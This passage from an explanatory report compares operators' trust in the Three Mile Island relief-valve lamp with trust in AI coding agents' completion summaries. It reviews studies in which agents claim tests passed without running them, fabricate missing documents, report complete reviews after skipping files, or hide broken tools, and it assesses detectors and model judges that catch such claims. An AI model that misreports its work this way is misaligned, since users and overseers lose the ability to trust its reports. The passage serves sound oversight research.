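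The extra watchfulness did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at an average of only 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all participants carried out the wrong repair at the end. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the reverse. Participants who received false diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

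The two experiments suggest that people estimate q separately for each thing an aid does, and that they learn little about the other functions from seeing one fail. This is sensible if the functions are independent, but if the same defect affects two of them, the operator will be cautious about only the one they saw fail. The samples were small, and researchers still disagree about whether compliance and relying on silence vary independently.

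### What a visible failure does to trust

Reichenbach and colleagues used a later version of the same simulation to follow trust over time. They first trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults without help, and admitted only those who passed a test. The aid then gave half of the students 5 correct diagnoses, and the other half 20, before giving a false one at the end. Some students in each half also saw a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All of the students had been told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

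The researchers tracked trust in the two groups that worked longest, using ratings on a ten-point scale. In the group with no early failure, trust rose as the aid kept working, then dropped sharply after the false diagnosis at the end, to slightly below where it had started. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the failure at the start and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the first group's level. The second failure reduced it again, though by less than the first.

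The effect on checking was smaller but lasted throughout the session. Students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, and the others checked 92.0 per cent. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. If trust grew steadily with each success, the longer run should have led to more errors, but with only 11 errors the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

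Six of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had not looked at everything they needed to. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. So at most one student noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. In the model's terms, d depends on the person making the check as well as on the instrument. A student who clicks through the readings out of habit spends the full effort c but learns very little. By contrast, the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island did take in the pipe temperature but found an explanation for it.

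According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects experts and people working in teams. The simulator results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since warnings alone did little but experiencing a failure reduced errors considerably. Experiencing a failure can only have this effect if people recognize it as a failure. People will keep trusting a lamp, or any other signal, if they never find out about its errors.

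### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to diagnose complacency. To show that someone checks too little, a researcher first has to work out how often an ideal operator would check. Even an ideal operator watching several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a fault appears, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that using the word is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

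The invented lamp illustrates their point, since an operator who never checks it will eventually miss a leak even though never checking is the best available policy. Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about medical and other systems that alert users to problems, argue that terms like "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss those problems. Organizations that accept the label tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. For example, if an operator checks too little because the gauge is behind the panel, the panel needs to be redesigned.

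The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues shows that people notice fewer failures under some conditions than others, and that they can notice nearly all of them when they have nothing else to do. This does not answer the objection, because people with three tasks might be right to give less attention to the one that usually needs no intervention. Answering it would have required stating how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a lapse in steering.

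Skitka's study comes closer. The group without an aid shows how many events an attentive person could catch, but that is not the same as the best use of the aid, especially since the group with the aid did better overall. The case is stronger where the aid gave wrong instructions. Participants knew the gauges were always right, so anyone who saw a gauge contradict the aid had no good reason to follow the aid. We can't tell from the error counts alone how many participants looked at the gauges.

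The spacecraft experiments go furthest in measuring checking, because their designers listed in advance the readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis and could score everyone against that list. Bahner and colleagues found that students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who missed it had looked at 49 per cent. This second group had therefore been checking less for some time beforehand, so the judgement that they were complacent rests on more than a single error.

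But this is a standard for a complete check, which is not always worth making. The students received a flat fee of €40 or €70, depending on the experiment, so a wrong repair cost them no money, while every click took time from their other tasks. They were told to check everything, but that does not show that doing so was worth their time. It is also hard to give a typical error rate, because results vary widely. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed a false diagnosis in earlier experiments of this type, compared with 12.5 per cent in their own. To answer the objection fully, an experiment would have to put a price on each check and each missed fault, tell participants how often the aid fails, and compare their behaviour with the break-even point.

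## What a light and a written summary each tell the reader

The model of checking treats a report of success as one signal with one error rate, which suits a lamp. But a completion summary usually contains several claims, which can differ in error rate, in the effort needed to check them and in the consequences if they are false. The table compares the two signals, using the relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island as the example of a status indicator.

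| Property | The relief-valve lamp | A completion summary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | One | Usually several |
| Meaning | The wiring fixes it | It depends on the wording and the task |
| What produces it | Power to the solenoid | A language model, which generates text from the session so far |
| Dependence on the process it reports on | It follows the command to the valve, but not the valve's movement | It comes from the same model that did the work |
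| Can the reader question it? | No | Yes, but the answer is another claim |
| How it misleads | It is dark while the valve is open | It asserts a success that did not happen, or leaves out a failure |
| Cost of a check | A few readings from other instruments | Anything from one command to hours of testing |

### How each signal gets its meaning

The lamp had a fixed meaning, but the operators misunderstood it. Engineers can permanently correct that kind of misreading with a better label or a different sensor, because the lamp behaves the same way every time. The words in a summary don't always correspond to the same events. "Tested" might mean that the agent ran every test, ran one of them, or only read through the code, and the same agent may use the word differently in its next session.

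A fixed meaning also makes it easier to estimate how often a lamp is wrong. In 1979, working from incomplete data, the NRC counted five times that a relief valve had failed to close properly, out of about 230 relief-valve operations in pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island. If the solenoid lost power as intended all five times, a lamp like the one at TMI-2 would have been dark with the valve open in about one of every 46 operations. The invented lamp in the previous section was wrong once in 10,000 times. At one in 46, with the same temperature sensor, a $15 check would be worthwhile whenever an undetected leak cost more than about $770.

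An agent is better placed than an indicator light to report a failure, because the text it works from normally includes any error messages. But the model that writes the summary also did the work, so one mistake can affect both. An agent that misunderstands a request may complete the wrong task and then describe it as the right one.

### Reporting an intention as a result

The operators at Three Mile Island assumed that a command had been carried out when it had not. Tockey (2015), in *HMI and TMI ("Three Mille Island", not "Too Much Information")*, a post to a system safety mailing list, describes a rule that guards against this mistake. Every device on a plutonium-purification system he had worked on had two indicators side by side, one for its commanded state and one for its actual state. As long as the sensors worked, an operator could see at once if a valve had not moved as commanded.

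A summary can confuse what the agent planned to do with what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this in the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions by comparing the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. Sentences can't be matched directly with commands, so they reduced all three records to sequences of six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organizing tasks, and everything else. They used a language model to identify the steps in the plans and the claims in the reports.

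An invented example shows how their measures work. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the way a program handles dates.

| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the code, edit the date function, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Two files read, the date function edited, a third file read, the date function edited again | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | "I corrected the date function and ran the tests" | write, execute |

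Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log, in order / all planned steps)

The log contains a read followed by a write, but no execute. Two of the three planned steps are there, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched to a claim / all logged actions)

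Each claim can match at most one action. The claim about the date function matches the first edit, and the claim about the tests matches none of the actions. The report therefore refers to one of the five actions, so omission is 0.8.

To measure how much of the log a reader could reconstruct, the researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions that the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines precision, the share of listed actions that are in the log, with recall, the share of logged actions that are on the list:

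F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the model would list one write and one execute. The log contains the write but not the execute, so precision is 1/2. The write is one of five logged actions, so recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.29.

The repair index shows whether the report is closer to the plan or to the log:

repair = (claims found in the plan, in order / all claims) − (claims found in the log, in order / all claims)

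Both claims appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. If the agent had finished by running the tests, divergence and repair would both have been zero.

### What the developer sessions showed

In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6 per cent of the agents' actions. The average reconstruction score was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

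The median scores, 0.949 for omission and 0.143 for reconstruction, largely reflect how short the reports were. With the median of 59 actions and four claims, a report can refer to at most 7 per cent of the actions. A reader who correctly listed one action for each claim would have perfect precision but would score only 0.13 for reconstruction. Both medians are close to these limits. The omission measure also counts log entries rather than facts, so a claim to have edited a file gets credit for one action even if the agent edited the file ten times. A useful summary has to leave out most of the log, and few users want to know about every file an agent opened.

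The reports also left out about as much information when the work was bad as when it was good. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user could not have treated missing information as a warning of bad work.

The repair index is more directly relevant to the comparison with the lamp. Its median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 of divergence. The typical report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when they departed furthest from it. The relationship was almost as strong after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records.

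This is only a loose parallel, because the lamp followed the command every time, while the reports drifted towards the plan on average. The way the measures work may also explain some of the relationship. A log that has little in common with the plan, for whatever reason, is likely to have little in common with the report, which raises both divergence and repair. The six action types are also coarse. "Execute" covers both running a test and searching files from the command line, so an agent could plan to run the tests, search the test files instead, report that it ran the tests, and show no drift.

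Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw conclusions only about the sequence of actions that a report implies. The drift does not show that agents intended to mislead or that their reports were wrong about outcomes. Departing from the plan was not a sign of poor work either, since it did not predict whether developers later changed the code.

All the sessions are coding sessions from one collection, and 83 per cent of them used the same agent, Claude Code. The drift result covers only sessions in which the agent stated a plan. In the reconstruction test, a model read the reports rather than people, and it came from the same family as most of the agents. A developer who knows the project might recover more from a report than the model did, or might skim it and recover less.

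### Action claims and outcome claims

The reports contained 20,641 claims of three kinds, each of which needs different evidence. Action claims, in which the agent said it had done something, such as "I ran the tests", made up 62.7 per cent. Outcome claims, in which it said what had resulted, such as "the bug is fixed", made up 32.0 per cent. In the remaining 5.3 per cent, the agent said it had not done something.

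| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would check it | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | Action | A command in the trace that starts the test program | The tests may have failed |
| "All tests pass" | Outcome | The test program's output, from a run after the last edit | The tests may not cover the bug |
| "The bug is fixed" | Outcome | A repeat of the steps that used to trigger the bug | The bug may still appear under other conditions |
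| "I did not change the settings file" | Non-action | A trace with no command that names the file | Another command may have changed the file indirectly |

A true statement about an action can suggest a false outcome, as the lamp did. If an agent runs the tests, sees them fail and reports only that it ran them, its user may infer that they passed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that agents claimed outcomes without taking the actions needed to produce them. One agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. Its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through the test files. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained only file reads, edits and commands that display the state of the local files. A third claimed to have created a numbered request to merge its code, but it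 had only looked at the results of automated checks and read some files. Other claims were accurate, including one about a review comment that the log showed the agent posting.

The session contains no test run, so the agent's sentence could not have depended on whether the tests would pass. They might still have passed, but someone deciding whether to release the code would learn no more about that from the sentence than the operators learned about the valve from the dark lamp.

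The study cannot show how common such claims were. A language model judged 52.8 per cent of the claims, and matching rules decided most of the others. When the researchers compared 99 of the model's verdicts with hand coding, the two agreed only 56 per cent of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that were rejected in hand coding, and rejected 7 that were accepted. The model-based check put the share of unsupported claims at 35.3 per cent, but its agreement with hand coding was too poor to support any inference from that figure, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw none. The same model supplied some of the matches used to calculate the omission figure, so its leniency would make reports look more complete than they were.

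### Questioning the agent

A user who doubts a summary can ask the agent what happened. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents could add to their reports when asked. They had agents work on 37 programming tasks and used a language model to write 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. The agents scored 93.6 per cent when they answered from a copy of their own session. A model that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent when it had the full record.

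This test is fairer to short reports than the omission measure, because the researchers excluded from it details they classed as trivial. A 36-point gap remained even on questions that two models independently rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions. In one session, the agent had identified a risk that someone who changed their password and then used another device would get a server error instead of an ordinary logout. Its progress reports did not convey this risk, so a supervisor would have had little reason to ask about it.

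Two human annotators each found that between 55 and 60 per cent of the gaps involved things that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. One report mentioned a test that used a fake database program, but did not identify the two test scripts or explain what each did. When the researchers had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same length, scores rose by only about eight points.

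Because models wrote the questions and read the reports, these scores are weak evidence of what a human supervisor would miss. The tasks were not a random sample and included too few difficult ones. The high score for direct questions shows that agents can answer questions about their own records, but not that they will withdraw a false claim when a user challenges it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a more systematic way to get a second account, in which the model separately reports how well it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. OpenAI judges these confessions very likely to be accurate and attributes most of their errors to honest confusion. Although OpenAI is assessing its own method, its findings give some reason to think that asking specifically about shortcuts is worthwhile.

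An agent's answers also depend on the record it has. When a session grows too long for a model to process, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary that later sessions rely on. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), one user's account of an incident in Claude Code, describes a script that hit a time limit before it could save its results. The summary listed two queries as completed because their results had appeared on the screen. The model in a later session treated the queries as completed, and so did a separate chat assistant when the user mentioned the results. The user discovered the error by opening the output file, which contained no successful results. This summary was meant for the next session rather than as a closing message to the user, but questioning either model would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

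### What a check involves

Seventeen days after the accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) ordered plants to identify in their procedures the indications that would reveal an open relief valve. Its examples were the temperature of the discharge pipe, an indication of valve position, and the temperature or pressure in the tank that received the steam.

These readings were quick to take but could be hard to interpret. The crew at Three Mile Island had blamed the hot pipe on a leak and leftover heat. The NRC also noted that where several valves discharge into a shared pipe, one open valve can raise the temperature readings for all of them. In the model's terms, the check had a low cost, c, but also a limited chance, d, of revealing an open valve.

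How long it takes to check a completion summary, and how certain the user can be afterwards, depend on the claim. A user can confirm within seconds, and with little doubt, that an agent pushed its changes by looking at the shared copy of the code. Confirming that a bug is fixed may take longer than fixing it did. Reading more of the record helps only up to a point. Xu and colleagues found that everything visible on the terminal contained nearly four times as much text as the reports, and that a model reading it scored 73.6 per cent, which closed about half of the gap between the scores for the reports and the full record.

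Software could make some of these checks easier. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and marking claims for which the log contains no such action. If no test program had run, a user who read "All tests pass" would see that immediately. The mark would serve much the same purpose as the second indicator in Tockey's example. When a claim did link to a test run, the user would still have to judge whether the agent had run the right tests.

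## How often agents' completion summaries are false

The value of these checks depends largely on how often agents claim success after failing. Several groups have measured this since late 2025, and their figures range from 3 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

### Failed tasks reported as successes

Advani analysed published results from tau2-bench, the benchmark behind the airline refund example. In each run, an agent deals with a simulated customer, and the benchmark compares the system's final state with the state a correct run would have left. Agents built on eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases used to claim success, such as "successfully", or to admit failure, such as "I cannot". By this method, agents claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (36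 per cent) and admitted failure in 753. The other 361 messages matched both lists of phrases or neither.

Matching phrases is a crude way to detect false claims of success. An agent that truthfully wrote "I have successfully changed your address" would be counted as making one if it then got another part of the request wrong. But a human reader checked 100 of the supposed false successes and agreed with 92 of the labels, so the count is probably roughly right.

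The rate depended on the type of task. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline runs and 47 per cent of failed retail runs, but in only 3 per cent of failed telecom runs. The telecom tasks include fixing a customer's device, and the simulated customer can see whether the fix worked. In the other two domains, only the agent can change the records. Agents may be less likely to claim a false success when the customer can check the result. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has one domain of this kind and it produced 15 false successes.

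The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, replaces the closing message with a status flag, which is about as close as an agent comes to having an indicator lamp. Agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times they finished, so their flag showed only that the agent had stopped work. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent) of their 1,879 failed runs that ended with a flag.

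A fixed format therefore doesn't make an agent's report reliable. But these figures can't show whether flags are less reliable than prose, because the AppWorld agents used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and did different tasks.

In both benchmarks, the agents could have succeeded. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 11 models on 200 tasks that the agents could not properly complete, to see whether they would say so. In some tasks, the file-reading tool did not work. In others, the file lacked the answer, or the document that the agent had to download did not exist.

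When the reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. When the document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45 per cent of cases. GPT-5 never did this. It often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic.

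The wording of the request greatly affected how often the three models that Guo and colleagues tested further concealed problems. Many requests demanded an answer in a set format, such as one of several options. Dropping that demand cut the rate of concealment from 87.5–95 per cent to 47.5–72.5 per cent, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer leaves no obvious place to report a broken tool. In another test, adding a sentence or two that told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut concealment from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. Even with those instructions, users can't assume that a task went well when the agent reports no problems.

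### Reviews that skipped files

In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but researchers have since tested for the same behaviour.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five reviews, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Nothing obstructed the work, and each model could process all the files for a review at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers ran each review 20 times per model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five, leaving 1,140 runs.

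They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent. The reports on those 774 incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| What the report told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| It did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
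| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups account for 80.4 per cent overall, ranging from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Only the first group made false completion claims as defined here, so its share, 52.8 per cent, is the better figure to compare with Advani's.

Some skipped files may not have mattered, so the researchers planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents reported. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but anyone who read their reports knew the review was incomplete.

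Getting agents to open more files did not make their reports more candid. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the main agent to hand parts of the review to subagents, additional agents that it starts and directs. Requiring subagents made reviews more complete, but when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in its report in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This may be partly because the main agent reads the subagents' summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

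These rates apply to long and fairly tedious reviews. The researchers used large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce false claims. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less fair to Anthropic's models.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Developers choose their own tasks, so a sample of their sessions gives a better idea of what users ordinarily read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 435 work reports at random from SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work before it, and another checked the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent) and more than one in 100 of those.

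"Unfaithful" claims here include those that go beyond the evidence as well as those that contradict it, so some may have been true. To find out what such claims are usually about, Yang and colleagues classified 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place, so the developer's request to merge them had not changed |
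| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent stated one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the previous version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to two types. In many cases, the agent had done real work and checked it. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests, but a user who confirmed this would still not have known that the changes had gone to the wrong place.

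After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. The times exclude the time users spent reading, thinking and typing. They also cover only claims that somebody noticed, and a false claim that nobody notices could do no harm or a great deal.

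*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found fewer false reports in harder work, in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The coding agents' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on agents they had tried to improve. All nine of those reports claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure were contradicted. With so few reports this is only suggestive, but it makes sense to believe an agent more readily when it admits a failure than when it claims a success.

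Although few reports were false, the 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on test cases that the builders had not seen. In 11 of those attempts, the agent scored at least 90 on the two practice cases the builder was given, but these 11 agents averaged only 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder could therefore truthfully report that its agent passed every available test while delivering something close to useless. Wang and colleagues would not count that report as false, because nothing in the builder's records contradicts it.

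### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The studies divide by different things and test models of different ages.

| Study | Share of what? | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | Failed runs | 36% claimed success | Eight from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Advani, status flags | Failed runs that ended with a flag, for two agent designs | 75.8% were flagged "success" | Four from around 2024, including GPT-4o |
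| Guo and colleagues | Runs with a broken reading tool | 62.5% did not mention the problem | Eleven from 2024 and 2025 |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that missed at least one file | 52.8% claimed to be complete | Twelve, mostly from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | All sampled work reports | 37.2% had an unfaithful claim | Whatever the developers were using |
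| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on building or improving agents | 15% contradicted the records | Five, including GPT-5.6 Sol |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. Advani and Smyth and colleagues looked only at work that had gone wrong, while Yang and colleagues also included work that had gone well. Longer reports have more chances to contain a mistake, so a count of reports with at least one unfaithful claim partly depends on how much agents write. Guo and colleagues made honest success impossible, so their rates measure how agents respond to an obstacle but not how often users meet one.

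None of the benchmark studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Developers' own publications about their models supply only part of the missing information. Nolan recalls that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI still lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic, and Anthropic now scores its Claude 5 models on false completion claims.

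OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Misaligned behaviour covers much more than false reports, so the rate of false completion claims might have fallen by more than half or not at all. OpenAI later added a warning that not observing failures does not establish that a system is reliable across settings.

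IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results for some of the newest models on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had 39 per cent. These are not rates of false summaries, because the benchmark measures shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key, and an agent can take a shortcut and report it honestly. The gap between the two models is still a reason not to apply one model's rate of false summaries to another.

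### The chance that a claimed success is false

The 45 per cent figure for airline tasks covers only runs that failed. A customer who reads that a refund has gone through needs to know q, the share of success claims that are false. Advani's counts include the false claims but not how many successful agents reported their success, though most presumably did. If all of them did, q for the three domains together is 616 / (616 + 8,146), or about 7 per cent. Other assumptions don't change the estimate much. If only 80 per cent of successful agents claimed success, q would be 8.6 per cent. If all did, and the 361 unclear messages were also false claims, it would be 10.7 per cent.

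Suppose that a check takes five minutes and reveals a false claim 80 per cent of the time. Both numbers are invented but plausible for looking up a booking or a bank statement. In the model, a check is worthwhile when the loss from accepting a false claim is greater than five minutes divided by q × 0.8. The last column of the table gives this threshold in the user's time.

| Tasks | True claims of success | False claims of success | q | A check pays if the loss exceeds |
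|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | about 177 | 11% | 56 minutes |
| Retail | 3,134 | about 424 | 12% | 52 minutes |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 0.4% | 25 hours |
| All three | 8,146 | 616 | 7% | 89 minutes |
| AppWorld flags | 589 | 1,425 | 71% | 9 minutes |

Most people would give up an hour to recover $686, so the airline customer should check the refund. In telecom a separate check would rarely be worth the time, partly because the simulated customer had in effect already checked by trying the phone. The telecom figure would not apply to a customer who hung up before doing so.

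The AppWorld row shows how much q depends on the difficulty of the work. Those older agents failed most of the tasks that they flagged, so a "success" flag was more likely to be false than true. q would also rise if a user gave a current agent harder work. The airline agents failed 22 per cent of their runs. If agents failed half of their runs and claimed success in 45 per cent of the failures, q would rise from 11 to 31 per cent. If they failed only 5 per cent, it would fall to about 2 per cent. Users who learn to trust an agent on easy tasks may therefore trust it too much on difficult ones, even if it claims success in the same share of its failures.

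A similar calculation for the file reviews gives a much higher q. If every agent that opened all the files claimed a complete review, 366 claims were true and 409 were false, so q is 53 per cent. If some of those agents did not make the claim, q is higher.

Yang and colleagues tested two automated detectors on 2,356 claims from the coding sessions, and the published accuracy figures imply that 484 of the claims, or 21 per cent, were unfaithful. This is not quite q, because the claims include counts and technical explanations as well as successes. But it suggests that if a developer picks one claim from a typical report, there is about a four in five chance that the record supports it.

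### Automated judges and detectors

A company that runs thousands of agents can't have someone check every summary, so a common solution is for another language model to read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs with several prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given a full description of what the agent should have done.

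The agents' wording seems to have misled the judges. The three judges that Advani examined for this effect rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge from 0.58 to 0.64, the highest of any judge.

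But wording can't be the whole problem, because judges also did badly on the AppWorld runs, where they saw only a list of the agent's commands and scored 0.54 at best. According to Advani, the judges took a long, complicated list of commands as a sign that the agent had finished the job. Advani then told them that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change if it only reads data. This helped GPT-4o a little and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse.

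Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained statistical detectors on runs with known outcomes, using word frequency for the customer-service runs and command frequency for the AppWorld runs. On tasks outside the training data, they scored about 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld. The detectors recognize patterns without verifying anything. In AppWorld, for instance, they learned that an agent that reads a lot of data, changes nothing and then reports success has probably failed.

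Such a detector is useful for deciding which runs to check. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of customer-service runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, so q was 50 per cent among them, and it works out at about 2 per cent among the rest. The same five-minute check would be worthwhile for a flagged run if the loss from a false success exceeded about 12 minutes, but for the others only if it exceeded nearly five hours. However, the detector has to be trained separately for each domain. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.7.

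Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector comes closer to a real check because it compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the types of unfaithful claim that the researchers had found earlier. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The published accuracy figures imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims with 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 with 78 false alarms.

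In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead, a discrepancy the simple request had missed. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates one.

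Even the simple request turned up 60 per cent of the unfaithful claims, which seems much better than Advani's judges did. Those judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and they had to judge a whole task at once, which may be harder than checking one claim at a time. Advani's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would judge.

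## Whether fluent and confident wording makes people rely more

Confident closing messages led Advani's automated judges to rate failed work higher. Human readers might react the same way, but most of the evidence about them comes from experiments in which a person decides whether to accept an AI's answer to a question. No published experiment seems to have shown one group a light or flag reporting finished work and another group the same report in sentences. The closest experiments change the form of a message but also change something else.

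### Bare signals and fuller messages

In a 2004 experiment, 16 people, some of them pilots, flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated aid sent them text messages about possible engine faults. The aid's advice was correct for either 60% or 80% of malfunctions. A polite version gave five seconds' warning before each message and sent none if the person was already looking at the right readings. A rude version interrupted without warning and prompted the next step before the person had finished the current one.

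People diagnosed more faults correctly with the polite aid and trusted it more. They did almost as well with the polite, less reliable aid as with the rude, more reliable one, so an aid's politeness can matter about as much as a sizeable difference in reliability. But the experiment varied the timing of the messages, not their fluency, and it didn't measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

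Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to comparing an indicator light with prose. Their participants answered reasoning questions, many about physics or probability, and then received advice on five of them. In one of the four experiments, some participants saw only a line saying that a given answer was correct, while others had a text conversation with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

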